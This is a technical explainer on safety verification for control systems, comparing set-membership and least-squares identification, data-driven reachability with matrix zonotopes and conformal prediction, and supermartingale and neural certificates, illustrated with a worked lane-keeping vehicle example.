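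## How tightly can measurements bound an unknown plant?

Measurements can bound an unknown parameter tightly enough for a safety proof, sometimes with only two readings. How far to trust the bound depends on the engineer's assumptions about the disturbances and the form of the plant's equations. Engineers mainly use two methods. Set-membership identification keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data. Least squares picks one best estimate, and a theorem bounds how far that estimate is likely to be from the true value.

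### Two bench measurements

Take the example vehicle, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with pushes of up to 0.1 and an unknown a. An engineer tests it on a bench and records two steps:

| Offset x | Command u | Next offset | Possible values of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 1.02 to 1.22 |
| −2 | 1 | −1.16 | 1.03 to 1.13 |

The first step gives a + w = 1.12, so a is within 0.1 of 1.12. The second gives 2a − w = 2.16, so a is within 0.05 of 1.08. Only values from 1.03 to 1.13 fit both. With the controller u = −0.5x, the closed loop then multiplies the offset by at most 0.63, and the bound on |x| is 0.1/0.37 = 0.27. This is inside the safety limit of 0.3, so the proof succeeds for every value of a that the data allow. (An engineer can also push the whole set of consistent plants forward in time to get reachable sets directly.)

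Each new measurement can remove values from the set but never add any. The true value stays in the set as long as every push is within the bound, even if the pushes follow no particular distribution or depend on each other. A worst-case safety proof already assumes such a bound on the road, so set membership adds little beyond the assumption that the bound also holds on the bench.

A larger noise bound makes the proof harder because it both widens the interval for a and allows stronger pushes in operation. With a noise bound of 0.12, the same two measurements put a between 1.02 and 1.14. The bound on |x| is then 0.12/0.36 = 0.333, and the proof fails. With these data, the largest noise bound for which the proof works is just under 0.11.

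Least squares gives a = 1.088 for the same data. If the two pushes are independent and uniformly distributed, this estimate is within 0.047 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. The set-membership interval is slightly wider, extending 0.05 either side of its midpoint, but it is certain to contain the true value if the noise bound holds.

### Why excitation matters

The second measurement is more informative because the vehicle is further out. A push of 0.1 can shift the inferred value of a by 0.1/|x|, which is 0.05 at an offset of 2. In normal operation the vehicle stays within the safety limit of 0.3, so a single measurement determines a to within 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 at best. If the true a is 1.08 and the air is calm, measurements at the safety limit are consistent with values up to 1.41. The bound on |x| is then 1.15, nearly four times the limit, and taking more calm readings does not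 tighten it.

A controller that keeps the plant steady therefore produces poor data for identifying it. Least squares has the same difficulty because its standard error is proportional to 1/√(Σx²). The two bench measurements have Σx² = 5, and matching that sum inside the safety limit takes at least 56 readings.

The engineer may also not know the steering strength b, which multiplies the command u. Both bench measurements used u = −0.5x, so the data then bound only a − 0.5b, which lies between 0.53 and 0.63. That is enough to prove the controller u = −0.5x safe, because a − 0.5b multiplies the offset in its closed loop. Proving the controller u = −x safe requires a bound on a − b, which these data don't provide.

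Control engineers call the missing property persistent excitation. It requires that, over every window of m steps, the average of z·zᵀ be at least α² times the identity matrix for some fixed α > 0, where z is the vector that stacks the state and the command. This means no combination of states and commands may stay close to zero. The bench data violate this because x + 2u is always zero. Adding a small random amount to each command usually fixes this, and most of the theorems below assume something similar.

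### Least-squares rates

Sarkar and Rakhlin (2018), in *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems*, analyse a single run of a linear plant whose state the engineer measures exactly. They assume independent disturbances with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a stable plant, the error in the estimated model after T steps is proportional to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a plant on the edge of stability, the error falls roughly as 1/T. If every deviation grows when left alone, the error falls exponentially, because the state soon becomes much larger than the disturbances. Engineers can rarely collect such data from a dangerous plant, because they would have to let its state grow unchecked.

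Least squares can fail to converge even when the signal is far stronger than the noise. Sarkar and Rakhlin show this for plants like a pair of identical vehicles, both with a = 1.1 and no control. The two offsets soon grow in a fixed ratio, so we can't tell from the data which vehicle's past offset caused which vehicle's next one.

When sensors reveal only part of the state, engineers can estimate the plant's Markov parameters, which measure how strongly a command affects the measurement one step later, two steps later and so on. For the vehicle they are 1, a, a² and so on. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) estimates them from one long run cut into N overlapping windows. With Gaussian noise and random Gaussian commands, the error falls as 1/√N. The plant has to be stable because the unknown state at the start of each window adds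 an error term that would otherwise grow without limit.

Zheng and Li (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories*, remove the remainder by restarting the plant from zero N times. Their error bound shrinks as 1/√N. It also holds for unstable plants, but disturbances then make its constant factor grow exponentially with the length of the runs.

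Such constants can be enormous. In one example, the vehicle has a = 1, each run lasts seven steps, measurements are exact, and the random commands have ten times the standard deviation of the disturbances. At 95 per cent confidence, the theorem of Zheng and Li starts to apply at roughly 200 runs, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about seven million runs. The typical error would already be well below 0.1 after 200 runs, so the theorem, though correct, is far too conservative for planning a test campaign.

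### Set-membership rates

Set membership can converge faster because it makes use of extreme disturbances. Suppose the engineer takes all readings at x = 0.3. Each reading gives an upper limit on a that exceeds the true value by (w + 0.1)/0.3, and only the lowest of these limits counts. A push close to −0.1 therefore pins a down almost exactly, and a push close to +0.1 does the same for the lower limit. If the pushes are uniform, the closest of T pushes to −0.1 is on average 0.2/(T + 1) away from it. Least squares has to wait for the pushes to average out:

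| Readings | Set membership: average gap between upper limit and true a | Least squares: margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.0066 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.012 |

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, proved the first such rate for linear plants in which each state depends on past disturbances. They measure the set by its diameter, the largest distance between two parameter matrices in it. With n state variables and m commands, the diameter shrinks as n^1.5·(n + m)²/T, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that:

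- the disturbances are independent, with the same known limit in every coordinate
- states and commands stay bounded and keep exciting every direction
- in every coordinate, the disturbance has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to both ends of its range.

The 1/T rate requires the probability that a disturbance falls within ε of an end of its range to be at least proportional to ε. Uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances meet this condition.

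Only the rate depends on all these assumptions. The engineer computes the set from the data, and it contains the true plant whenever the noise bound is correct. A least-squares guarantee takes its error bound from a theorem, and in Sarkar and Rakhlin's result that bound depends on the unknown plant. Other versions compute the bound from the data. Li and colleagues compared set membership with two of these in simulations of a Boeing 747's linearised flight dynamics, and set membership gave smaller sets than the 90 per cent confidence regions of least squares.

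Set membership appears to scale much worse with dimension than least squares. For a system with ten state variables and two commands, its theoretical rate becomes better than that of least squares only after about 1.7 million steps, ignoring constants. Simulations showed no such penalty, and Li and colleagues think it probably comes from their method of proof. Computation is a more definite drawback, because every measurement adds constraints.

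The shape of the disturbance set also matters. In a power grid, wind and solar sites of different sizes disturb the system by different amounts, so a single limit for all coordinates doesn't fit. Enclosing the true disturbance set in a larger cube keeps the true plant in the parameter set, but it can stop the parameter set from shrinking because the disturbances never reach some faces of the cube.

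Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, allow disturbances from any bounded convex set. If they require disturbances to come close to every point of the set's boundary, as an earlier convergence proof did, the estimation error for uniform disturbances shrinks only as T^(−1/n), where T is the amount of data and n is the number of state variables. This matches the least-squares rate for two state variables, but with six, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. They also consider a weaker requirement, that disturbances reach thin slices of the set next to selected boundary points, which improves the rate in some cases.

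### Bilinear and analytic plants

*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (Yi, Lu and Yu, 2026) extends the fast rate from linear plants to those in which commands multiply the state, as in some models of heating and ventilation. The number of steps needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The noise must be independent, symmetric and bounded, with a density that falls away from its centre in a regular way, and it must sometimes reach its limits. The typical size of the state may grow no faster than polynomially. In the paper's simulation, the set of plants consistent with the measurements was smaller than a least-squares confidence region, even when that region's confidence level was only 1 per cent.

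*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers any plant of the form x(k+1) = Θ·φ(x, u) + w, where the engineer knows the functions φ but not the coefficients Θ. The functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, as is true of polynomials, sines and exponentials. If the commands are random and bounded and the plant stays bounded, least squares converges at a rate of 1/√T. Set membership converges at about 1/T if the noise also reaches its limits. Simulations of a pendulum and of a drone with seven unknown parameters showed both rates.

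Random commands can fail completely if the functions aren't analytic. Musavi and colleagues give the example

x(k+1) = a·f(x(k) − 4) + b·u(k) + w(k),

where f is smooth but exactly zero for negative inputs. Commands stay within 2 and disturbances within 1. Starting from 0, the state can never exceed 3, so the term with a never acts and no amount of data reveals it. A mechanical end stop that the plant never touches during testing would cause the same problem. The set-membership interval for a at least stays as wide as it was at the start, so a proof that uses it still covers the end stop.

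Apart from logarithmic factors, the rates compare as follows:

| Source | Plant and data | Least squares | Set membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Rakhlin | Linear and stable, exact state, one run | 1/√T | – |
| Oymak and Ozay | Linear and stable, partial measurements, one run | 1/√N | – |
| Zheng and Li | Linear, partial measurements, N runs | 1/√N | – |
| Li and colleagues | Linear, exact state, one run | – | 1/T |
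| Yi and colleagues | Bilinear, exact state, one run | – | 1/T |
| Musavi and colleagues | Known analytic functions, exact state, one run | 1/√T | 1/T |

Set membership is therefore the better choice when the engineer knows a tight noise bound and disturbances often come close to it. Least squares is better for Gaussian noise, which has no bound, and for noise whose only known bound is very loose.

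### Can the data reveal the noise bound?

If the assumed bound on the pushes is too loose, the set stops shrinking before it closes in on the true a. Suppose pushes never exceed 0.05 but the engineer assumes 0.1. With measurements at x = 0.3, the interval always extends at least (0.1 − 0.05)/0.3 = 0.17 on either side of the true a. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the leftover width is at most proportional to how much the assumed bound exceeds the true one.

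The noise bound can be estimated as the smallest one that any parameter value can reconcile with the data, but this estimate can be too low. For the two bench measurements it is 0.027, with a = 1.093, which is far too low if pushes can really reach 0.1. Using it also shrinks the set of possible parameter values to a single point, which is almost certainly wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true limit from below as data accumulate, so it never includes a safety margin.

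Adding a margin to the estimated disturbance bound gives a set that contains the true plant with a chosen probability and still shrinks at about 1/T, where T is the number of time steps. But the size of the margin depends on how often disturbances come close to their limit, so the engineer has replaced one assumption about the noise with another. If a severe gust occurs in one step out of a thousand, independently of the others, 500 steps of data have a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Reachset-conformant identification has the same limitation because it fits the disturbance set to recorded runs, which may not include such a gust.

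### Noise that isn't independent

Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the vehicle by −0.1 while the engineer takes every reading at x = 0.3. Least squares then underestimates a by 0.33, however many readings there are. A vehicle with a = 1.2 appears to have a = 0.87, and a standard confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Set membership gives the interval from 0.53 to 1.2, which contains the true value. Readings on both sides of the lane would cancel the error in least squares, but the engineer would have to suspect a crosswind to know to take them.

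Sensor noise causes a similar error. *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy state readings bias least squares regardless of the amount of data, because the same reading error appears in both the regressor and the noise term, which makes the two correlated. If the typical reading error is a third of the typical offset in independent bench trials, the least squares estimate of a approaches 0.9 times the true value as trials accumulate. A vehicle with a = 1.2 then seems to have a = 1.08, and an unsafe closed loop passes the proof.

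Zhang and colleagues correct this by using the previous state reading as an instrumental variable, because it is related to the current state but not to the current reading's error. This restores the 1/√T rate for stable linear plants with Gaussian noise, if the command can influence every state and the matrix that multiplies the state is invertible.

With set membership, the engineer can allow for sensor error by widening the interval for a. If each bench reading may be wrong by up to 0.01, the interval grows from 1.03–1.13 to 1.02–1.14. If the same sensor is used in operation, the bound on |x| is 0.292, so the proof still succeeds.

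### When the equations have the wrong form

Every method so far assumes that the engineer has chosen the right equations, and informative data from far outside the operating range make this assumption more important. Suppose the vehicle really follows

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − 0.03·x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k).

This plant produces both bench measurements exactly, with pushes of −0.05 and 0. Set membership with the linear model still returns 1.03 to 1.13, and the proof still gives a bound of 0.27. But near the middle of the lane, the cubic term is negligible, and the vehicle behaves as if a = 1.2. A steady push of 0.1 takes it to 0.304 at step 7, past the safety limit.

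Further measurements might reveal the mistake. At x = 0.3, measuring a push of more than 0.08 away from the middle would rule out every remaining value of a, which would prove that some assumption is false. As long as some values remain, the equations could still have the wrong form.

With the method of Musavi and colleagues, the engineer could include a cubic term with an unknown coefficient from the start. The two bench measurements would then narrow a only to the range 0.98 to 1.28, and the proof would fail until the engineer had more data.

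## Can reachable sets be computed directly from recorded trajectories?

Yes, engineers can compute reachable sets from recorded trajectories without choosing a single plant model. If they know a bound on the disturbances, they can find every linear model that fits the recordings and compute a set that contains every state those models could reach. If they don't know a bound, they can set some recordings aside and use them to measure how wide the set must be to contain a new run with a chosen probability.

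### Covering every model that fits

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, consider a linear plant x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k). The matrices A and B are unknown, and w(k) lies in a known zonotope D. The method has four steps:

1. Stack the recordings. Each recorded state becomes a column of a matrix X, the command at that moment a column of U, and the next state a column of X₊.
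2. Describe the noise. The recorded disturbances form an unknown matrix W, with X₊ = A·X + B·U + W. Since every column of W is bounded, W lies in a matrix zonotope N, which is a zonotope built from matrices instead of vectors.
3. Subtract every admissible noise matrix and solve for A and B. If Z is X stacked on top of U, and Z† is its pseudoinverse, the result is the set M = (X₊ − N)·Z†. It contains every pair [A B] that fits the data.
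4. Multiply this set by the current states R(k) and commands U(k), then add the disturbances: R(k+1) = M·(R(k) × U(k)) + D.

The method requires Z to have full row rank, which is n + m for n state variables and m commands. The theorem then guarantees that R(k) contains the plant's true reachable set at every step. This holds because the true [A B] belongs to M, so the states it leads to are always among those computed.

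The two bench measurements from the previous section, at offsets of 1 and −2, both used the command u = −0.5x, so they fail the rank condition if the steering strength is unknown. If the steering strength is known to be 1, only a is unknown, and step 3 gives

a = 1.088 + (2w₂ − w₁)/5,

where w₁ and w₂ are the two pushes. With pushes of up to 0.1, a lies between 1.028 and 1.148.

This is wider than the set-membership interval of 1.03 to 1.13, because step 3 includes pairs of pushes that are inconsistent with every value of a. For example, if w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 0.1, the first measurement requires a = 1.22 and the second a = 1.13. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) excludes such pairs with constrained matrix zonotopes, which add linear equations that the zonotope's factors must satisfy. In the example, this brings the interval back to 1.03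 to 1.13.

The constraints matter more as data accumulate. Suppose the engineer takes T readings at x = 0.3. Without constraints, all the pushes can take their worst-case signs at once, so the uncertainty in a stays at ±0.1/0.3 ≈ ±0.33 however large T is. The constraints rule out contradictory combinations of pushes, so the interval can keep shrinking as T grows.

Step 4 also treats states and commands as unrelated. For the controller u = −0.5x and the wider interval for a, the bounds on |x| are 0.1, 0.265 and 0.536, so the proof fails at step 3. If an engineer first substitutes the controller into the equation, the bound is 0.284, which is safe over any horizon. Doing the same for a neural controller would require linear bounds on its output, like those that closed-loop verification tools compute.

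In a simulated example with five state variables and 30 recorded steps, the data-driven sets contained the model-based ones throughout. The plain method took 8 milliseconds, about the same as a calculation with the true model. Constrained matrix zonotopes gave smaller sets but took 12 seconds. Adding the knowledge that some state variables don't influence each other shrank the sets further and took 20 seconds.

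### Nonlinear plants

For nonlinear plants, Alanwar and colleagues fit a new linear model around the centre of the current set at each step. They widen the next set by the disturbances, the range of the model's errors on the recorded data, and a margin for points between the recordings. This margin depends on the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and command, and on the covering radius δ, the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest recorded one.

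Suppose a plant follows x(k+1) = sin(πx(k)), and every recording starts at a whole number. Each recorded next state is 0, so the fitted model predicts 0 and matches the data exactly. But from x = 0.5 the plant moves to 1, so the model's error there is 1. The Lipschitz constant L is π, and the largest distance δ from any state to the nearest recorded point is 0.5. The 2020 paper's margin of L·δ = 1.57 covers the error, but the 2021 paper uses half that margin, 0.79, which is too small. Halving is correct in this example only if δ means the spacing between recorded points.

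Both numbers are hard to obtain in practice. The papers suggest estimating L from the steepest change between recorded points, but without noise this can only underestimate L. The 2020 paper's simulation of a chemical reactor left out the margin. The resulting sets still contained the model-based ones, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that they would. In the 2021 reactor example, the sets computed with the method for linear plants did not contain the model-based sets.

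The 2021 paper also includes a hardware test on a small autonomous car, using recordings from other drives and an assumed noise bound. The computed sets enclosed the car's true path, but each covered only one step, and the test did not verify a controller.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no noise bound. It turns past prediction errors into an error bound for a new case. The engineer fits a model on some of the data, then gives each of n held-out cases a score that measures how badly the model predicted it. For a permitted failure probability α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

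k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new case then satisfies

P(score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 100 held-out cases and α = 0.05, k is 96, so q is the fifth-largest score. The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 scores. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

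For a reachable tube, each calibration case should be a whole trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that calibrating each time step separately at 95 per cent would not guarantee 95 per cent coverage for the whole run. The usual solution is to scale the errors so that later, less predictable steps don't dominate, then score each trajectory by its largest scaled error.

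Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, build such a tube from a linear model fitted by least squares. They run the model from the recorded start of each held-out trajectory with the recorded commands, and take the largest scaled prediction error as that trajectory's score. They then push the starting set and all allowed commands through the model and widen the result at each step according to the threshold.

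The standard formula's 95 per cent coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out data, but an engineer has only one set. With 100 held-out trajectories, the true coverage falls below 95 per cent for about 44 per cent of sets. Huang and colleagues therefore use the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest, which cuts that share to 3.7 per cent. Achieving 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 59 held-out trajectories, regardless of the horizon.

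An engineer who has a candidate set can test it on fresh runs and count how many leave it. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared this holdout method with conformal prediction on a simulated oscillator. With 1,500 fresh runs and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the holdout method gave an average upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the failure probability, compared with 2.8 per cent for conformal prediction. They recommend conformal prediction mainly for adjusting a poor set.

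The score can also come from the recorded states alone, without a plant model. One option is a polynomial called the inverse Christoffel function, which is small where recorded states are dense and grows quickly away from them. For one state variable with mean m and standard deviation s, the simplest version is 1 + (x − m)²/s². The estimated reachable set consists of all states where the function is below a threshold. Higher-degree polynomials can follow curved shapes.

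### What the noise bound buys

Huang and colleagues compared their tube with the matrix-zonotope method on the same five-dimensional plant. They gave the matrix-zonotope method the true noise bound but gave their own method no bound. When every state variable received the same push, as in the original example, the matrix-zonotope sets had 2.6 times the volume of the tube. When the pushes were larger and independent for each variable, the sets had 47 million times the tube's volume, or about 34 times its width in each direction. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the volume of the matrix-zonotope sets by at most 16 per cent.

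The smaller sets have a weaker guarantee. A matrix-zonotope set contains every state that the noise bound allows, while a 95 per cent conformal tube may miss one run in twenty. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set need not be close to the full reachable set. If a rare gust throws the vehicle far off course in 1 per cent of runs, the tube can exclude all of those runs.

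### Changing the controller

A tube calibrated with one controller may fail with another, because a new controller takes the plant to different states. Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation, comparing their method with two that calibrate the set's distance from the recorded states instead of the prediction error. The table gives the percentage of new runs that stayed inside each tube, against a target of 95 per cent:

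| New runs | Prediction error | State, with fitted model | State, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recordings | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Start at corners of the starting set | 100.0 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New feedback controller | 100.0 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and extreme constant command | 100.0 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The prediction error still works as a score when the controller changes because, in a linear plant, the accumulated effect of the disturbances does not depend on the commands. The controller affects the score only through errors in the fitted model. A formal guarantee for a new controller needs a bound on those errors, and Huang and colleagues leave a method for finding that bound from data to future work.

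This tube has about six times the volume of the other two. It covers every allowed sequence of commands, so it does not reflect how feedback limits the offset. For the example vehicle with a = 1, commands of up to 0.1 could move it 0.7 to one side in seven steps. The tube would therefore fail to prove the loop safe, even though the controller keeps the offset within 0.2.

Other recent methods analyse the closed loop itself:

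- Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a neural model of the plant and use conformal prediction to bound its error. They then compute reachable sets for a neural controller and train it to stay provably safe for longer. They tested the method in seven settings, including lane following and drone control.
- Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, train a network to translate the state into variables that change almost linearly. A linear controller then works on these variables. The error margin comes from runs along many reference paths, so it also applies to new paths from the same planner. The largest example is a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables.

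A planner can undermine such a guarantee by choosing among many plans. As *JEPA-Shield* (2026) notes, conformal coverage applies to one new case drawn in the same way as the held-out cases, not to every plan the planner examines. If the planner prefers plans that look safe, it may favour those whose safety the model overestimates most.

### Certificates trained on trajectories

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network V as a safety certificate. V must be at most 0 on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set. Over a horizon of T steps, it must also rise at each step by less than

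(smallest V on the unsafe set − largest V on the starting set)/T.

A trajectory that meets this condition can't climb high enough to become unsafe within T steps.

The training algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories that influenced the result, so that training on this list alone would give the same network. The shorter the list, the lower the bound on the probability that a new trajectory violates the conditions. With 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, the bounds were:

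| Simulated plant | With a certificate | Checking the same runs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight state variables | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two state variables, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

Direct checking gives a better bound in every case, and for the first plant it took 6 seconds instead of about two hours. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is still useful because it could help design a controller. In practice, they enforce the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets only at a finite number of points, so a complete proof would also have to cover the gaps between those points.

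An earlier method, used for comparison, can guarantee safety for every trajectory, but it needs Lipschitz constants and far more data. For a simulated motor, it needed 257,149 samples to reach 99 per cent confidence. The new method reached the same confidence with 1,000 trajectories, but only for the weaker claim that at most 1 per cent of runs are unsafe.

### What a plant model still adds

A plant model can make predictions about unrecorded states. The bench measurements at offsets of 1 and −2 apply near the middle of the lane only because the engineer assumed a linear equation. Without such an assumption, the data have to include measurements from the middle of the lane too. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) bounds how much coverage a conformal method can lose away from its calibration points. The loss depends on how densely those points are spaced, and the bound assumes that the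 error distribution changes gradually between them.

With a physical model, the engineer also knows what to change when the plant changes. If a drone picks up a parcel of known weight, the engineer can update the mass and repeat the proof. With recordings alone, someone has to record flights with the parcel first. Matrix-zonotope methods can include some physical knowledge, such as known limits on entries of A and B. But a single entry may combine mass, friction and the length of a time step, so measuring the mass more accurately doesn't necessarily narrow the limits on that entry much.

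## How is a probability of staying safe proved?

To prove a probability of staying safe, an engineer assigns a probability distribution to the disturbances and then bounds the share of runs that fail. The engineer can get this bound by dividing the state space into cells and solving a finite model, or by finding a certificate, a function of the state whose expected value does not rise as the plant moves.

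A probabilistic guarantee suits disturbances such as wind, which has no firm maximum. Worst-case proofs also have to cover runs that will never happen in practice. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) calls this unreasonably conservative for many random systems.

The vehicle with a = 1 and u = −0.5x again follows x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), but each push w is now an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03. The vehicle starts at 0 and must stay within 0.3 for ten steps. A worst-case proof works for pushes of up to 0.15, which is five standard deviations. The chance that any of the ten pushes is larger is about 6 in a million, so the risk of leaving the lane is at most 6 in a million. The true risk is much lower, below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, because a single push slightly over 0.15 doesn't take the vehicle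 out of its lane.

As with the random pushes in the first section, though, the vehicle is certain to leave the safe set eventually. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that this is true of any bounded safe set when each step adds Gaussian noise. Researchers therefore often prove a reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that the plant reaches a goal set without first entering an unsafe set. A drone, for example, then has to stay safe only until it lands.

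### Dividing the state space into cells

Let p(x, k) be the probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps from state x. It is 1 in the goal set and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere, p(x, 0) is 0, and for larger k

p(x, k) = E[p(x′, k − 1)],

where x′ is the random next state and E is the average over the disturbance. For safety alone there is no goal set, and p(x, 0) is 1 throughout the safe set.

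A computer can't store p for every state of the plant. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a solution that Alessandro Abate and co-authors developed. They replace the plant with a finite Markov model, in which each state represents one cell of the plant's state space and has fixed probabilities of moving to the others. They also bound the difference between the model and the plant.

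The error comes from treating every state in a cell as if it were the centre. If p changes by at most L per unit of distance and the cells have width h, each step adds an error of at most L·h/2, so the error after N steps is at most N·L·h/2. For the vehicle, moving x by d shifts the next state by 0.5d, which changes the probability of any event by at most 0.5d/(0.03·√(2π)). L is therefore about 6.65, and reducing the ten-step error to 0.01 takes about 2,000 cells. Four state variables at the same resolution would need 1.6 × 10¹³ cells.

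In an interval Markov model, each transition has a range of probabilities that holds for every state in the cell, and the calculation assumes the worst values in the range. This can give a much tighter bound. From anywhere in the lane, the chance of leaving in one step is at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so a model with a single safe cell bounds the ten-step risk by 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. Splitting that cell at |x| = 0.2 into an inner and an outer part lowers the bound to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

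### Certificates with a non-rising expected value

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. Suppose V is a supermartingale that starts at V₀ and is never negative. By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever reaches a level λ > 0 is at most V₀/λ. The proof stops each run when V reaches λ, which keeps the average of V at or below V₀. If a share q of runs reach λ, those runs alone contribute at least qλ to the average, so q can't exceed V₀/λ.

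For the vehicle, try V = x². Its expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.0009, which is above the current value when the vehicle is near the middle of the lane. V is therefore not a supermartingale, but its expected value rises by at most c = 0.0009 per step. Adding c for each remaining step turns it into one, so

P(V reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (V₀ + c·N)/λ.

Here V₀ = 0, N = 10 and λ = 0.3² = 0.09, and the bound on the risk is 0.1. This bound is correct, but it is more than 10¹⁵ times the true risk.

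A little of this slack comes from adding the full c at every step, even though V tends to fall when the vehicle is away from the middle. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) avoids this by letting the certificate depend on the number of steps left. For the vehicle, a quadratic certificate of this kind lowers the bound to 0.0956.

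The rest of the slack arises because the proof with x² uses only the mean and variance of the noise. If the noise is zero in 99 per cent of steps and otherwise pushes the vehicle by 0.3 to one side or the other, its standard deviation is still 0.03, so the same proof applies. The vehicle then reaches the limit at the first push, and the chance of at least one push in ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0956. This equals the bound, so no proof that uses only the mean and variance can improve on it.

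A certificate that grows faster can give a tighter bound because large Gaussian pushes are rare. The expected value of V = exp(300x²) rises by at most 0.474 per step, while V goes from 1 in the middle of the lane to 5.3 × 10¹¹ at the limit. The bound is then (1 + 4.74)/(5.3 × 10¹¹), or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. For the noise with rare large pushes, that figure would be almost nine billion times too low.

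| Method | Bound on the ten-step risk | Relies on the Gaussian shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof, plus the chance of a larger push | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| One cell | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Inner and outer cell | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| V = x² | 0.1 | No |
| V = exp(300x²) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |

### Neural certificates for reaching a goal

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a reach-avoid probability of at least ρ, a function V has to meet these conditions:

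- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 per step.

Ville's inequality implies that the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1 − ρ. The plant also can't avoid both forever, because the average of V would then eventually become negative, which is impossible. It therefore reaches the goal first with probability at least ρ.

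Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.1 of the middle of the lane and has to get within 0.05 of it before its offset x reaches 0.3. The function V = x²/0.01 is at most 1 at the start and at least 9 once the offset reaches 0.3, and its expected value falls by at least 0.0975 per step while the vehicle is more than 0.05 from the middle. This proves that the vehicle succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.889, however many steps it takes.

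For more complicated plants, researchers train a neural network as V. A verifier then divides the state space into cells and checks the conditions on each one, allowing for how steeply V can change within the cell. It splits cells where the check is inconclusive. States where a condition definitely fails are added to the training data as counterexamples, and the loop repeats until every cell passes or time runs out. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts the controller during training, so the controller with the final guarantee may differ from the original one.

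High probabilities are difficult to prove this way. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to climb from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and such a steep function needs very small cells. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which has to climb only from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks can be. The table gives average times for four tasks with two state variables, with and without these two changes:

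| Task | Time to prove 99.9999% | Highest probability proved without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 42 s | 99.9%, in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 175 s | none |
| Pendulum | 137 s | 80%, in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 137 s | 80%, in 252 s |

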